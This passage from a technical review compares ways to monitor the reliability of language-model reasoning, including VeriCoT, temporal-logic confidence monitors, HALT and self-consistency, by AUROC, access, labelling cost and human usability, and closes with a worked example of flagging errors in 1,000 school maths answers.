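VeriCoT's yes/no verdict has an AUROC of 0.73 on ProofWriter. The AUROC is only 0.52 on BioASQ and 0.53 on SARA, because VeriCoT flags right answers there nearly as often as wrong ones. Outside the logic puzzles, accuracy is only 3 to 7 percentage points higher among answers that pass, though the paper calls passing a strong predictor of a correct answer.

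This comparison is somewhat harsh on VeriCoT, because it checks the reasoning, and bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer. For a tax decision, a step with no basis in the law is worth finding even if the conclusion is correct. VeriCoT also identifies the faulty step and the kind of fault, which no confidence score can do. It suits short arguments from written rules, where each step has a clear logical form. A long trace with false starts and abandoned ideas would be much harder to translate into logic.

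### Rules about events

Temporal logic doesn't have to describe confidence. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a system that must sound an alarm within k steps when its data begin to drift. In the notation used so far, where the arrow means "if … then", the rule is:

□(drift → ◇[0,k] alarm)

A rule that an alarm must follow drift in time needs no calibration, because breaking it is itself a system failure. Breaking "confidence is always at least 0.7" is only a sign that the answer may be wrong, and someone has to measure how reliable that sign is for each model and task.

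An event rule has a different weakness, which is that the monitor must be able to observe every event in the rule. Kekatos and colleagues warn that incomplete recording can leave the failure out of the trace. If the system doesn't detect the drift, the formula above is satisfied even though no alarm sounds.

Rules about confidence can be combined with rules about procedure. For example, one could require the model to use a calculator within three steps whenever its confidence falls below 0.7. If the model doesn't, it has definitely broken procedure, and the program can run the calculation itself. The threshold still determines how often the check happens, but the monitor no longer has to judge an answer unreliable just because confidence is low. The case for temporal logic is stronger for agents that use tools, where events such as searches and payments are easy to record, than for monitoring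 confidence alone.

### Does a formula help people find the mistake?

No published study appears to have tested whether a report such as "confidence fell below 0.7 at step 14" helps people find errors in a reasoning trace. The closest evidence, which is about reading STL, is discouraging.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of STL rules guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose between "valid" and two kinds of "invalid", and were right 45% of the time. Half the rule sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Presenting the rules as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did better but tended to be overconfident.

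The participants' task was harder than reading a monitor's report because they had to consider every plan the rules allowed. A teacher looking at a flagged trace needs to understand only one threshold and one step. The study is therefore better evidence against complicated mined formulas than against a simple rule like "always at least 0.7". It also shows why claims of readability need testing. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the people making it.

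Even if people understand the rule, the flagged step may not contain the error. Confidence often falls when the model revisits an earlier step, so the mistake may be several steps back. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) raises a similar concern about highlighting uncertain tokens in code, where programmers may mistake uncertain tokens for errors.

People also tend not to look for mistakes in answers they agree with. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that trust in a model depended mainly on whether users agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. A flag might counteract this by directing attention to a particular step, or users might dismiss the flag because they agree with the answer.

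Tools that show the argument itself look more promising. In a case study from *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a user of an interactive tool traced the errors in a 97-step calculation to a borrowing mistake in subtraction. The tool also marked steps affected by earlier errors, which a confidence formula can't do. But one user's success doesn't show that the tool works in general.

Step-level scores may be more useful to models than to people. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) gave models their failed reasoning with a confidence score for each step and asked them to try again. The models corrected more answers than when they were told only that the answer was wrong, and stronger reasoning models benefited most. A monitor that identifies a weak step could provide similar feedback, although the scores in that paper didn't come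 from STL formulas.

### Access, time and labels

An STL monitor needs the probability of every token in the trace. Shapiro and colleagues say most providers' interfaces return at most 20 log-probabilities per token, which is more than enough because the monitor uses only the chosen token's. But the provider has to return log-probabilities for the reasoning as well as the final answer. If it hides the reasoning or replaces it with a summary, the monitor has no trajectory to score. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by using open models.

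The final answer's probabilities are a poor substitute. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals, the answer's log-probability received a negative weight in all four reasoning models, so higher confidence in the answer counted against it once the other signals were known. If the full reasoning is visible but its probabilities aren't, one can feed the text through an open model, as HALT does. The resulting trajectory measures how predictable the text is to the open model, so the formulas would need refitting and retesting.

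Mao and colleagues report that scoring with their full method takes an average of 0.55 seconds per example, or about nine minutes for 1,000 answers. Labeling is the greater burden, because the formulas' probabilities become unreliable on a new task, which then needs its own labels.

| Method | Access needed | Labels needed | Extra cost per answer | Information in a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | Number of tokens | A few, to set a threshold | Almost none | The trace is long |
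| STL monitor | Probability of each chosen token | Yes, from the same task | About half a second | A broken rule, often with the step |
| HALT | 20 log-probabilities per token | About 60,000 in the published version | One pass through a small network | A probability |
| Self-consistency, eight samples | Text of the answers | None | Seven more traces | The answers disagree |
| VeriCoT | Text of the reasoning | None | Several model calls and a solver run | The faulty step and kind of fault |

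### What would 1,000 answers look like?

Suppose a school uses a model to answer 1,000 mathematics questions and 200 of the answers are wrong. Teachers review every answer the monitor flags. The table assumes, as before, that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Alarms to catch 100 errors | False alarms among them | Alarms to catch 160 errors | False alarms among them |
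|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 500 | 400 | 800 | 640 |
| 0.60 | 388 | 288 | 708 | 548 |
| 0.64 | 345 | 245 | 665 | 505 |
| 0.75 | 236 | 136 | 524 | 364 |
| 0.90 | 128 | 28 | 293 | 133 |

The AUROCs of 0.60 for mean token probability and 0.64 for the full STL monitor are averages over the 12 combinations in *Confidence over Time*. At the lower setting, the STL monitor saves the teachers 43 reviews compared with mean token probability. They still have to read 345 answers, 245 of which are right, and 100 errors get through. The monitor finds 31 more errors than the roughly 69 they would find by reviewing 345 answers at random. The share of errors is 15% among the answers it passes, only slightly lower than the 20% among all answers.

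If the model makes fewer mistakes, most alarms are false. With 20 errors in 1,000 answers and the same AUROC of 0.64, a monitor that catches ten of the errors raises about 310 alarms, 300 of them false. Teachers who find only one error in every 31 flagged answers may soon stop reading them carefully.

The school could also use the monitor to decide which questions get more computing. Sampling seven further answers for only the 345 flagged questions takes 2,415 extra traces, instead of the 7,000 needed to do so for every question. But the 100 errors that the monitor missed would not be resampled, and routing by confidence can work poorly in practice. Althoubi cites an experiment in which Ding used a confidence score to choose among three models of different strength. This scored 0.36, while always using the middle model scored 0.40.
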